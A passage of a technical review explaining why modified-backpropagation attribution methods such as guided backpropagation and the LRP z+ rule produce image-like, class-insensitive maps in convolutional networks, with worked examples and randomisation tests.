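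DeconvNet would match guided backpropagation exactly only if max-pooling selected every active position and no inactive ones, which it cannot do. In the example, it leaves out the position with 0.2, where the filter was active. If all four responses are zero, it still selects one of them, and DeconvNet sends back a filter that points away from the patch. This would happen in one block out of 16 if the four responses were independent. It probably happens more often in practice, because neighbouring patches overlap and tend to leave the same filters inactive.

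Adding filters does not remove these errors, so DeconvNet never recovers the image perfectly, even in theory. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may explain the texture-like patterns in its maps. Guided backpropagation avoids the error in blocks of zeros because it still checks whether each filter was active.

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much the pooling switches reveal about an image. They trained networks to reconstruct images from a classifier's output, with the switches, the pattern of active ReLUs, or both as extra information. The error with the switches alone was 36 per cent lower than with the ReLU pattern alone, and the error with both was 15 per cent lower than with the switches alone. The switches therefore contain plenty of information that DeconvNet can use to produce a picture.

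Guided backpropagation depends much less on the pooling switches. When Mahendran and Vedaldi ignored the switches and put each value in the centre of its pooling block, the picture was still clear, and arguably crisper than DeconvNet's.

### Deep random networks

In a deeper network, the signals that reach the first layer's ReLUs have passed through all the later layers, with a backward ReLU at each one, so they are no longer single output weights. Nie and colleagues argue that these signals still behave like independent Gaussian values with mean zero. If so, the calculation for three layers applies to a network of any depth.

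Their argument looks at how a signal arrives at one first-layer unit, q. It is a sum over the units t in the next layer:

Σₜ γ_qt · 1[unit t is active] · max(0, Rₜ),

where γ_qt is the weight between the two units and Rₜ is the signal arriving at t. Unit t has a great many incoming weights, so any one of them has almost no influence on whether it is active. Nie and colleagues therefore treat γ_qt as independent of the condition in the brackets. Each term then averages to zero, and the sum of many such terms is approximately Gaussian.

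For guided backpropagation, this step ignores the effect that produces the copy. If q is active, a positive γ_qt makes t slightly more likely to be active, so the active units have slightly positive weights from q on average. Each weight's influence is tiny, but it has the same sign for every t, and the factor max(0, Rₜ) is never negative, so the terms add up. As a result, the signal arriving at q tends to be larger the more active q was. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) points out that the signals and activations are no longer independent once the later layers have aligned them.

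Fortunately for the theorem, the dependence makes the copy better. Suppose the signal arriving at each filter were exactly proportional to the filter's response, wᵢ·uⱼ. The average term would then be proportional to

(c²/2) · uⱼ,

which is the patch itself, with its length as well as its direction. Sending the activations back through the same filters in this way would restore the differences in contrast that the three-layer network loses. Zheng and colleagues prove that signals proportional to the activations give a map at least as well aligned with the input as independent random signals do. Their proof assumes that the filters all have the same length and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random filters with many weights.

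Researchers who were not studying attribution maps had also found that random networks are easy to run backwards. *Why are deep nets reversible* (Arora, Liang and Ma, 2015) proves that if a ReLU network's weights behave like random numbers, the same weights used in reverse can generate the input from a hidden layer. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves a related result for convolutions. Multiplying certain sparse signals by the transposed matrix of random Gaussian filters almost preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

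Experiments with deep networks agree with the theory. Nie and colleagues found that in a 16-layer VGG-16 network with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the input photograph in fine detail, while the gradient gave noise. They also compared the maps for two randomly chosen logits on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, the two gradient maps differed much more than the two guided backpropagation maps or the two DeconvNet maps.

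Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of depth in a VGG-16 with random weights. They applied the guided rule to the top layer, then to the top two, and so on, and used the true gradient in the remaining layers. As more layers used the guided rule, the map's direction matched the image more closely.

Zheng and colleagues show that the theorem holds for any distribution of filter weights with no preferred direction, not just a Gaussian, and they extend it to other backward rules. In their tests on VGG-16, weights drawn from a ring-shaped distribution, which also has no preferred direction, worked as well as Gaussian ones. When they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes some directions more likely than others, the maps still resembled the photograph, but the match was significantly worse and the colours were distorted. Trained filters favour some directions much more strongly,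 particularly those corresponding to edges, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

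## What training changes in the map

In a VGG-16 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, the guided map of the tabby cat was clean but lacked part of the background. The same network with random weights had reproduced every detail. Nie and colleagues call the trained network's result partial image recovery. Guided backpropagation still copies the photograph, but the learned weights determine which patches appear in the copy. The map therefore contains information about the model, but very little of it concerns the class.

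### Patches that drop out

A patch can appear in the map only through filters that are active on it. Random filters point in all directions, so about half of them are active on any patch. VGG-16 has 64 filters in its first layer, and if they were random, the chance that none would be active on a given patch would be 1 in 2⁶⁴. Trained filters cover fewer directions. Nie and colleagues argue that this leaves "dead zones", groups of patches on which no filter is active.

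Suppose training left the two-pixel network with only the filters at 0°, 45° and −45°. On the patch (−1, 0), their weighted sums are −1, −0.71 and −0.71. All three ReLUs output zero, so the patch adds nothing to the map, whatever signal arrives from the layers above.

Many first-layer filters in trained networks detect edges, so Nie and colleagues expect patches without edges to drop out at that layer. Flat areas can also disappear because the weights of an edge filter, such as the 3×3 filter with columns of +1, 0 and −1, add up to zero. Even if a constant term keeps the filter active all over a flat area, each pixel there receives backpropagated signals through every weight of the filter once. If those signals are equal, the weighted contributions add up to zero.

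Higher layers remove more of the image from the map. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the guided map of a bird photograph in a trained VGG-16 kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches. To find out where the losses occurred, they also started the backward pass at a middle layer, using that layer's own activations. The branches reappeared, but the colours did not. They conclude that colour disappears in the bottom layers and the background disappears in higher layers, where it fails to activate the units. Mahendran and Vedaldi also found sharp edges and a suppressed background in a trained AlexNet, an older network, using a method close to guided backpropagation.

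A patch appears in the map only if a chain of active units, which Nie and colleagues call an active path, connects it to the logit. The forward pass determines which units are active, so this does not depend on the class being explained. The class can affect the map only through the signals that travel back along these paths.

### Edges from a single filter

A map can emphasise edges even if the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, applies the ReLU and adds up all the results to give a single output S. Let w(k, l) be the filter's weights, with k and l running from −1 to 1, and let a(i, j) be 1 where the unit at position (i, j) is active and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

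∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σₖ Σₗ w(k, l) · a(i − k, j − l).

The filter covers the pixel from nine positions and multiplies it by a different weight at each one. Only the positions with active units contribute to the gradient, so its value is determined by which of the nine units are active. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, which means the gradient can take at most 512 values across the image.

A single row of pixels and a filter with weights −1, 3 and −1 are enough to show the effect. The row in this table is dark on the left and bright on the right, and it continues the same way past both ends.

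| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's response before the ReLU | 1 | 1 | −3 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both flat areas have a gradient of 1, although one is five times as bright as the other. The gradient differs only near the edge, where one unit is inactive. Raising the bright pixels from 5 to 50 would leave the gradient unchanged. If we lowered them to 1.5, every unit would be active and the edge would vanish from the map.

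The derivation works for any filter, including a random one. When Adebayo and colleagues applied several attribution methods to a random filter, the maps looked like the output of an edge detector. Guided backpropagation gives the same map as the gradient here, because every ReLU receives a signal of +1 and the backward ReLU therefore removes nothing.

In an ordinary network, the two maps differ because the signals have both signs and vary from place to place, which breaks up the edge pattern in the gradient. Guided backpropagation passes only the positive signals, so the pattern is more likely to remain. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to stacked convolutional layers but do not prove it.

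Adebayo and colleagues compared explanation maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants. Their maps also changed least when the researchers randomised the weights of the network, an ImageNet classifier called Inception v3. When they blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the guided backpropagation map looked much like the one for the full photograph.

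Nie and colleagues used an even simpler detector, which subtracts the value of each pixel's left neighbour from the pixel's own value. The guided maps from a trained VGG-16 looked very similar to the detector's output at first glance, but they left out some of the background, while the detector drew brightness changes wherever they occurred. The guided maps can leave out this background because it activates nothing in the network's higher layers, and an edge detector has no such layers.

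A map that looks like an edge drawing could still be faithful if the classifier relied on outlines. However, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, cite evidence that deep convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. For example, these networks classify an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture as an elephant. Modified backpropagation methods still tend to highlight contours.

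### Why the choice of class matters so little

Nie and colleagues explain the missing effect of the class by looking at fc1, the first dense layer of VGG-16. It has 4,096 units, each of which receives input from all the features that the convolutional layers produce. Let Gₘ be the guided map for the m-th unit of fc1, and let Vₘₖ be the signal that arrives at this unit from the logit of class k. After rescaling, Nie and colleagues write the guided map for class k as

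Σₘ max(0, Vₘₖ) · Gₘ / Σₘ max(0, Vₘₖ).

This is a weighted average of the 4,096 maps, and the class affects only the weights. If every Gₘ were the same map F, the average would be F for every class. F would be the photograph as filtered by the convolutional layers.

Nie and colleagues plotted a histogram of the incoming weights for each of two randomly chosen units of fc1, the 26th and the 44th. The histograms were very similar, and both looked like narrow Gaussian curves. Nie and colleagues inferred from this that the maps Gₘ sent back by any two units of fc1 are almost the same.

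The histograms do not justify this approximate step in the argument. A histogram shows how many weights have each value, but not which feature each weight belongs to. A unit with weights (1, −1) has the same histogram as a unit with weights (−1, 1), but the two respond to opposite things. The inference would also apply to the true gradient, which passes through the same weights, yet gradient maps do change with the class. ResNet-50 is a further difficulty for the argument. Its only dense layer produces the logits, so it has no equivalent of fc1, but Nie and colleagues found that its guided maps behaved much like those of VGG-16.

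The formula for the average is inexact because the backward ReLUs in the convolutional layers act on the combined signal from all the units of fc1. Combining the units' separate maps therefore does not exactly give the map of the combined signal. This error would remain even if the maps Gₘ were identical, because signals that give the same map separately can cancel when they are added.

The backward ReLU provides a better reason for the maps to be alike. Take two long lists of independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation c, standing for the signals from two classes. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles, is close to 0. Setting the negative values to zero leaves two lists without any opposing signs, and their similarity rises to

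(c²/2π) / (c²/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

Passing both lists through a layer of random weights roughly preserves their similarity. The next backward ReLU raises it to about 0.49, the third to 0.60 and the tenth to 0.87. Without the backward ReLUs, the similarity would stay near 0, which is why the gradient differs between classes. Trained weights are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide to a trained VGG-16. But they show how signals from different classes can become more alike at every layer even when the units' weights are not similar.

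An experiment by Zheng and colleagues supports the conclusion about trained networks more directly than the histograms do. They started the backward pass from the most active tenth of the units in a layer, and then from the least active tenth of those that were active at all. From the bottom layers, the two sets gave noticeably different maps. The difference shrank with each move up, until both sets gave much the same map as usual. Mahendran and Vedaldi had also found that such pictures depended less on the choice of neuron than on the pooling switches and the pattern of active ReLUs.

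### Two classes, one map

Nie and colleagues repeated their comparison of maps for two random logits on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a trained VGG-16. As in the random network, the average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. The distance was slightly smaller for guided backpropagation than for DeconvNet, so the method with the cleanest pictures was also the least sensitive to the class.

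The large distance between the gradient's maps does not prove that they explain the classes well. Two maps of unrelated noise are also far apart, and so were the gradient's maps in the random network. The small distance for guided backpropagation is more informative, because a map that stays the same for two classes cannot explain what distinguishes them.

Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one on 200 photographs, rather than comparing two random classes out of a thousand, which will often both be absent from the photograph. They measured how alike the maps were with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Most of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, gave almost identical maps for the two classes, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was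 between 0.4 and 0.8.

Nie and colleagues also made changes too small to see in a photograph of a panda, which led the trained VGG-16 to classify it as "busby", a tall fur hat. They used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of a derivative. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

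They take the change in the gradient map as evidence that it is sensitive to the class. This evidence is weak, because gradients can vary widely between nearly identical images even when the class stays the same. The result for guided backpropagation is harder to dismiss, although it comes from one photograph and a comparison by eye. The alteration changed the activity of the later layers and switched the network's decision from panda to busby, but the guided map for the busby decision was almost the same as before and still clearly showed a panda.

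### Which layers affect the map

To find out which trained layers removed the background from the guided map, Nie and colleagues built versions of VGG-16 with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights in all later layers. As they included more of the trained convolutional layers, more patches disappeared from the map, up to conv5-1, the first layer in the fifth and last group of convolutions. Loading the rest of the trained weights made almost no further difference.

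The version trained up to conv5-1 still had two random convolutional layers and three random dense layers. Its logits were therefore random combinations of features, and it could not classify anything. Yet its guided map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's.

In the second series, they loaded the trained weights for every layer but one, which stayed random. When that layer was the first, conv1-1, the map was blurry. This is expected because every guided map is a sum of first-layer filters, so it lacks sharp lines if those filters haven't been trained to detect edges. Randomising conv3-1 gave a clean map but restored much of the background. The map was also clean with a random conv5-1, but the background remained absent. The earlier convolutional layers therefore affected the map more than the later ones.

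These pictures show that guided maps depend at least partly on the model. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps stayed almost unchanged whichever layer they randomised, but Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised.

Changing the later layers can also affect the map if the change is drastic enough. Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in these layers to zero instead of making them random, and the map lost much of its content. In the dense layers, for instance, they kept only 0.25 per cent of the inputs. This left few routes back to the convolutional layers, whereas random weights still provide many. The map therefore depends on whether the later layers let enough signal through, but hardly at all on what they have learned.

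The information left in the map comes mainly from the convolutional layers. The map shows which patches have active paths, drawn with the first layer's filters. A visible patch activated units high in the network, but not necessarily units that favour the class in question. A patch may be blank because it failed to activate the higher layers, or because it activated units whose total effect on the logit was negative, in which case the backward ReLU removed it.

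Zheng and colleagues view these maps more favourably, arguing that they show the information a model uses in its decision, even though they do not score each pixel's importance. In one example, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a loupe, a small magnifying glass, as a tub. They compared maps for successive layers and saw colour and background fade while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. In their reading, the network treated the drain as part of a tub.

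The drain probably did excite the higher layers, and the comparison is a good way to notice that. But the guided map for "loupe" would probably have shown the same drain, so we cannot tell from a guided map whether the drain raised the logit for "tub", lowered it or made no difference. Covering the drain and running the network again would be a more direct test.

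## Methods that pass back only positive relevance

Guided backpropagation deletes negative signals on their way back to the pixels. Several other methods leave out the negative weights instead, so negative signals never arise. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015 and still in use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses it in connection with classifiers that rely on accidental cues such as watermarks. With one common choice of settings, LRP produces nearly the same map for every class.

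### Dividing up the logit

LRP treats the logit as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. The total stays the same in every layer, which is called conservation.

Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i in the lower layer, wᵢⱼ the weight from unit i to unit j above it, and Rⱼ the relevance of unit j. The contribution of i to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The simplest version, LRP-0, shares out relevance in proportion to these contributions:

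Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

The z⁺ rule counts only the positive ones:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (max(0, zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, zₖⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

A more general rule multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts β times the negative shares, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop also use the z⁺ rule.

Suppose a unit with three inputs has an output of 1 and a relevance of 1.

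| | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Contribution | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Relevance, LRP-0 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Relevance, α = 2 and β = 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Relevance, z⁺ rule | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

All three rules conserve relevance, since each row adds up to 1. Conservation therefore does not show that a rule has divided the relevance correctly. The z⁺ rule gives the third input no relevance, even though that input affected the unit more than either of the others.

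LRP-0 keeps the negative contributions. In a ReLU network without constant terms, it produces the same map as multiplying the gradient by the input. Zheng and colleagues describe the maps as noisy and say this is why LRP came to treat positive and negative contributions separately.

### Choosing a root point

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives rules of this kind from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function around a point from its value and slope there. The method expands each layer separately, because a suitable point should be easier to find for a simple function than for the whole network. For one active ReLU unit without a constant term, the expansion around a point ã is

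f(a) = f(ã) + Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ − ãᵢ).

If ã is a root point, where the unit's output just reaches zero, the terms in the sum add up to the unit's output. Deep Taylor Decomposition treats each term as the relevance of one input.

A unit has many root points, and the relevance values depend on which one is used. For the unit in the table, (0.8, 1.6, 1) is a root point because 2.4 + 1.6 − 4 = 0. It is 0.2 below the actual input in the first value and 0.4 below in the second. Multiplying these differences by the weights gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the same as the z⁺ rule. The root point (0, 0, 0) gives the LRP-0 values. The root point closest to the actual input gives about 0.35, 0.04 and 0.62, so the third input has the largest share even though it lowers the output.

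Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, found no principled way to choose between such rules. They prove that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If the root points can vary with the input, the theory can justify any map.

They also prove that a valid root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, which is the area around the input where the network's gradient does not change. They tested this in a random network with three layers of ten units each. Every rule they tried put some root points outside the region, and some root points left the network's output unchanged. The Taylor derivation does not guarantee that the z⁺ rule gives a correct explanation, although users of LRP have cited it as a reason to trust LRP's maps.

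PatternAttribution, a later method, learns its root points from data to separate the signal in a layer's input from noise. The root points are therefore no longer arbitrary, but the maps still have the same problem with later layers as those of the z⁺ rule.

### How the class disappears

Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so each step of the z⁺ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. A full backward pass multiplies many such matrices together. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a product of non-negative matrices tends towards a rank-one matrix, which maps every vector to a multiple of one fixed vector.

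In one example, a network has two classes and two units in every layer, and every step back multiplies the relevance by the same matrix, [[2, 1], [1, 2]], written row by row. Conserving relevance would require dividing the matrix by 3, but this would not change the direction of any relevance vector. The relevance starts as (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B, so it ends as the first and second columns, respectively, of the product of the matrices from all the steps. The cosine similarity of these columns therefore measures how similar the two classes' relevance maps are.

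| Steps | Columns for [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | Cosine | Columns for [[2, −1], [1, 2]] | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.80 | (2, 1) and (−1, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 0.976 | (3, 4) and (−4, 3) | 0 |
| 3 | (14, 13) and (13, 14) | 0.997 | (2, 11) and (−11, 2) | 0 |

After ten steps, the positive matrix gives (29,525, 29,524) for one class and (29,524, 29,525) for the other, so a reader could not tell the two maps apart.

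Each new column is a sum of the old columns with positive weights. For example, (5, 4) is twice (2, 1) plus (1, 2), so its direction lies between theirs. The angle between the columns therefore shrinks with every step. A negative weight can place a new column outside the old pair. The matrix with −1 in it lengthens both columns and rotates them by the same angle, so they stay perpendicular at every step.

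A rank-one matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying it by a relevance vector r gives (γ·r)c. The class and the later layers can change only the number γ·r, and rescaling the map for display removes that number. The picture c still depends on the image and the earlier layers, because the matrices closest to the pixels largely determine it.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. Two non-negative columns are perpendicular only if no position is nonzero in both. The matrix [[2, 0], [0, 3]], for instance, has perpendicular columns and does not mix its two inputs, so their relevance stays separate.

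The end of the proof also excludes columns with a single nonzero entry, which may never become parallel to the others. For example, the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 2]] has columns (1, 0) and (1, 2), which are neither zero nor perpendicular, but the cosine between the columns of its powers rises only to 0.71. If every entry of the limit is positive, these exceptions cannot occur.

A real network has a limited number of layers, so the effect depends on how quickly the columns line up. A rough calculation with independent Gaussian weights suggests that this happens very fast in wide layers. After one layer of the z⁺ rule, the signals from two classes have a similarity of about 0.32, the same as for guided backpropagation. After a second layer with 512 active units, the similarity is about 0.99, compared with 0.49 for guided backpropagation. Because the z⁺ rule uses only positive weights, the part the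 two signals share adds up across all 512 units, while the differences partly cancel.

Convolutional layers slow convergence between distant positions in an image. A unit near the top and one near the bottom may share no inputs for several layers, so their columns are perpendicular. Signals at the same position can converge long before signals from distant positions do.

### Measuring the convergence

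The full matrix for a network such as VGG-16 is too large to examine directly, since the first layer alone has 64 × 224 × 224 activations, or about 3.2 million. Sixt and colleagues therefore devised a simpler measure, cosine similarity convergence (CSC). They run an image through the network, replace the relevance at a late layer with a vector of random Gaussian numbers, v₁, and propagate it back. They then do the same with a second random vector, v₂. If r(v₁) and r(v₂) are the relevance vectors that arrive at a lower layer, the measure there is

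CSC = r(v₁)·r(v₂) / (‖r(v₁)‖ ‖r(v₂)‖).

Two random vectors with many entries start with a cosine close to 0. If the layers in between act as a rank-one matrix, they turn both vectors into multiples of c, which lie along the same line. In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculate the cosine separately at each position in the feature maps. A high value therefore shows that the mixture of features at a position has become fixed, but the strength of the relevance can still vary between positions.

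On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, every method reached a cosine of at least 0.99 except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image. The z⁺ rule was among the fastest to converge. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, but still exponentially. LRP with α = 5 and β = 4, which keeps a large negative part, converged less strongly on VGG-16.

The effect also occurs in shallow networks. In a six-layer network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the median for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999.

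Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad also converged, although the theorem does not cover them because they use negative weights. Their backward ReLUs make signals more alike at each layer, as in the rough calculation for guided backpropagation, even without a product of non-negative matrices.

### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT measures the effect of the whole difference between the image and a reference, such as a blank or blurred picture, whereas the gradient measures the effect of an extremely small change. The relevance at the output is the difference between the logit for the image and the logit for the reference. DeepLIFT propagates this relevance back through the layers, keeping track of positive and negative relevance separately.

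Sixt and colleagues trace DeepLIFT's exceptional behaviour to its rule for linear layers. Under this rule, a negative weight can turn positive relevance into negative relevance, and another negative weight further down can turn it back. Evidence for a class and evidence against it therefore keep affecting each other throughout the backward pass.

To test this explanation, they removed the exchange from DeepLIFT, so that positive relevance passes only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. Positive relevance is then multiplied by a chain of non-negative matrices, as with the z⁺ rule, and converges. Negative relevance is multiplied by non-positive matrices, but the product of two of these is non-negative, so it converges as well. As they had predicted, the altered DeepLIFT converged, and it was among the fastest to do so. In the first layers of ResNet-50,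 the measured cosine fell to 0, which they attributed to numerical instability.

The matrix [[2, −1], [1, 2]] behaves in much the same way if we replace its one negative entry with zero. With the negative entry, the cosine between the columns is 0 after any number of steps. Replacing it gives [[2, 0], [1, 2]], for which the cosine is 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83 after one, two and three steps and continues to rise towards 1. The theorem excludes some matrices that converge anyway, including this one, whose second column has a single nonzero entry.

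The altered DeepLIFT is stronger evidence than a comparison between existing methods, which differ in many ways at once. It still used a reference image and tracked positive and negative relevance separately, and removing the exchange between the two was enough to cause convergence. The experiment does not show that DeepLIFT's maps are correct. They depend on the choice of reference, and a method can respond to the class without explaining it well.

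### Contrastive and composite LRP

Researchers have tried to make LRP maps depend on the class again while keeping them clean. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for other classes from the map for the class of interest, which cancels what they share. In the two-unit example, the maps after three steps are (14, 13) and (13, 14). Scaling each to sum to 1 and subtracting the second from the first gives about (0.037, −0.037). Keeping the positive part and rescaling it gives (1, 0), which clearly belongs to class A.

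Sixt and colleagues point out that subtracting one scaled map from the other makes the result more sensitive to the class but does not stop the convergence. The difference between the two maps shrinks with every layer. It is less than 4 per cent of the map after three steps and about 0.002 per cent after ten. If the product were exactly rank-one, the two scaled maps would be identical and their difference would be zero.

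The differences between class maps can also become alike. With many units and repeated multiplication by one matrix, the largest shared pattern fades out in the subtraction, and the next most persistent pattern usually dominates. Contrastive maps for different pairs of classes would then show versions of that pattern, possibly with opposite signs.

Composite LRP applies LRP-0 to the dense layers, where negative weights can still separate the classes, and the z⁺ rule to the convolutional layers, which give the map its clean appearance. Its maps do change with the class, but Sixt and Landgraf argue that this relies on distant positions mixing very little in convolutional networks. The z⁺ rule produces a fixed picture for the convolutional layers, and the dense layers only make parts of it brighter or darker.

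For example, if the last convolutional layer has 8×8 positions, LRP-0 supplies an 8×8 grid of strengths. The fine detail within each area is much the same for every class, as in Guided Grad-CAM. Sixt and Landgraf add that the map is still insensitive to the later convolutional layers.

### One account for both families

The rank-one theorem explains the z⁺ rule but not guided backpropagation, which keeps negative weights, and Nie and colleagues' theorem about random networks explains only the latter. In a preprint, Zheng and colleagues propose a single explanation for both. They regard all these methods as the ordinary gradient with some terms filtered out, and call the filters "negative filtering rules".

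A rule belongs to this class if filtering increases the inner product between the signal sent back and the activations of the layer it reaches. An active unit has a positive weighted sum y = w·a, where w is its weight vector and a is the vector of activations below. If the unit receives the signal r from above, it sends back rw, whose inner product with a is ry. Guided backpropagation deletes the terms where r is negative, which raises the total because ry is then negative too. The z⁺ rule instead deletes negative weights, which also reduce the total because the activations and the relevance are never negative.

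The claim is not exact for RectGrad, because its threshold removes small positive contributions as well as negative ones. If four contributions are 1, 1, 1 and 5 and the threshold is 2, filtering lowers the total from 8 to 5. In a network where positive and negative contributions nearly balance, removing the negative ones will usually raise the total by more than removing the small positive ones lowers it.

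Zheng and colleagues also ignore the denominators in the z⁺ rule, because researchers rescale the finished map anyway. But each unit has its own denominator, so ignoring them is not equivalent to rescaling the whole map by a single factor.

A larger inner product with the input also does not guarantee a better copy of it. Suppose the input is (1, 0), the positive terms add up to (2, 1) and the negative terms add up to (−1, −1). The gradient is then (1, 0), which matches the input exactly. Deleting the negative terms leaves (2, 1), which doubles the inner product but lowers the cosine similarity with the input from 1 to 0.89. The argument therefore holds only if there are many filters whose components perpendicular to the input cancel, as they do in a random network.

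The similarity between these methods is visible in their maps. LRP and RectGrad end by multiplying the result by the pixel values, and Deep Taylor Decomposition uses a special rule for the first layer because pixel values can be negative. When Zheng and colleagues left out these final steps, the maps from all the methods looked very similar to those from guided backpropagation, in both random and trained versions of VGG-16.

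When Zheng and colleagues tested different random weights, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule behaved like guided backpropagation. Ring-shaped weights did as well as Gaussian ones, and uniform weights did worse. Zheng and colleagues count this against the theorem of Nie and colleagues, which they read as predicting that Gaussian weights would do better than both alternatives. But the theorem proves only that Gaussian weights are sufficient and implies nothing about other distributions.

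The poor result for uniform weights is also surprising given the paper's own explanation. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and the weighted sum of that many uniform values is already close to Gaussian. If the patch's values are of similar size, the average active filter should differ from the patch's direction by only about one per cent. Uniform weights do favour some directions, but in the first layer this effect seems too small to explain a large difference, so something else in the set-up may have contributed.

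Zheng and colleagues' proof for deep networks assumes that filters have equal length and are at right angles to one another. They also checked whether VGG-16 meets these conditions. The filters came close when the weights were random, but the trained filters were more similar to one another and varied more in length. This is consistent with the trained network producing weaker copies.

The sharpest disagreement with the rank-one account is about removing weights. According to Zheng and colleagues, the account predicts that no change to the later layers can affect the map. But when they set most of the weights in those layers to zero, including all but the first row and column of each convolutional filter, the maps lost much of their content. They think random weights still let each layer align the signal with its activations, while removing weights interrupts this alignment.

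But the rank-one theorem does not cover this case. Setting most weights to zero produces columns of zeros and pairs of columns that share no nonzero position, and the theorem excludes both. Signals that start from a few positions may then never mix with the rest of the image. The loss of content is therefore consistent with either account.

The two accounts also explain partly different things. The rank-one theorem explains why relevance under the z⁺ rule ends up as the same picture for different classes, but not what that picture looks like. The alignment argument explains why the picture resembles the input, and it extends to guided backpropagation. It is weaker for trained networks, because their filters no longer meet its conditions and only the experiments show how much of the alignment remains.

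## Testing whether a map depends on the model

Researchers can directly test how much an attribution map depends on what a network has learned by changing the network and drawing the map again. Adebayo and colleagues designed two randomisation tests that do this. In one, they replaced learned weights with random ones, and in the other, they trained a second network on wrong labels. They reported that guided maps did not change at all when the weights were randomised. A programming error partly caused that result, but the finding that the maps change little when later layers are randomised has held up.

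### Replacing learned weights

The weight test starts with a trained network, an image and the map that a method draws for that image. In the first version, called cascading randomisation, the researchers replace the weights of the last layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers and redraw the map for the same image. They then randomise the layer below as well, and continue downwards until no learned weights remain. In the second version, they randomise one layer at a time and keep the learned weights in all the others.

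The first step of the cascade already ruins the classifier, although the layers that detect edges and feathers still work. A map that explains why the network chose "bird" should change at this point. The cascade is less informative about the early layers, because all the layers above them are already random when it reaches them. Randomising each layer on its own, with the others left intact, separates their effects.

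The largest network Adebayo and colleagues tested was Inception v3, whose top five predictions included the right class for 93.9 per cent of ImageNet test images. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. They also tested two small designs, a convolutional network and a fully connected one with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units, and trained each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). On MNIST, the convolutional network classified 99.2 per cent of test images correctly and the fully connected network 98.7 per cent. The researchers drew the random weights from a truncated Gaussian distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

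Random weights can make the logits, and therefore the gradients, much larger or smaller. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the range −1 to 1 so that this change in scale would not count as a difference. They compared the maps by eye and with four measures.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with signs | The order of the pixels from the most negative score to the most positive |
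| Rank correlation without signs | The order of the pixels by the size of their scores |
| SSIM | Local patterns, in windows 5 pixels wide |
| HOG correlation | The directions of edges, in blocks of 16×16 pixels |

Each measure is 1 for identical maps. To see what a low value looks like, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and the average of each measure was within 0.005 of zero. But noise is a very weak comparison, because two maps that trace the outline of the same bird can score far above zero even if they come from different networks.

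The gradient map changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers of Inception v3 cumulatively from the top down. They also judged Grad-CAM, the coarse class map, to be sensitive to the weights. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change in any of the networks, whether the researchers randomised the layers cumulatively or one at a time.

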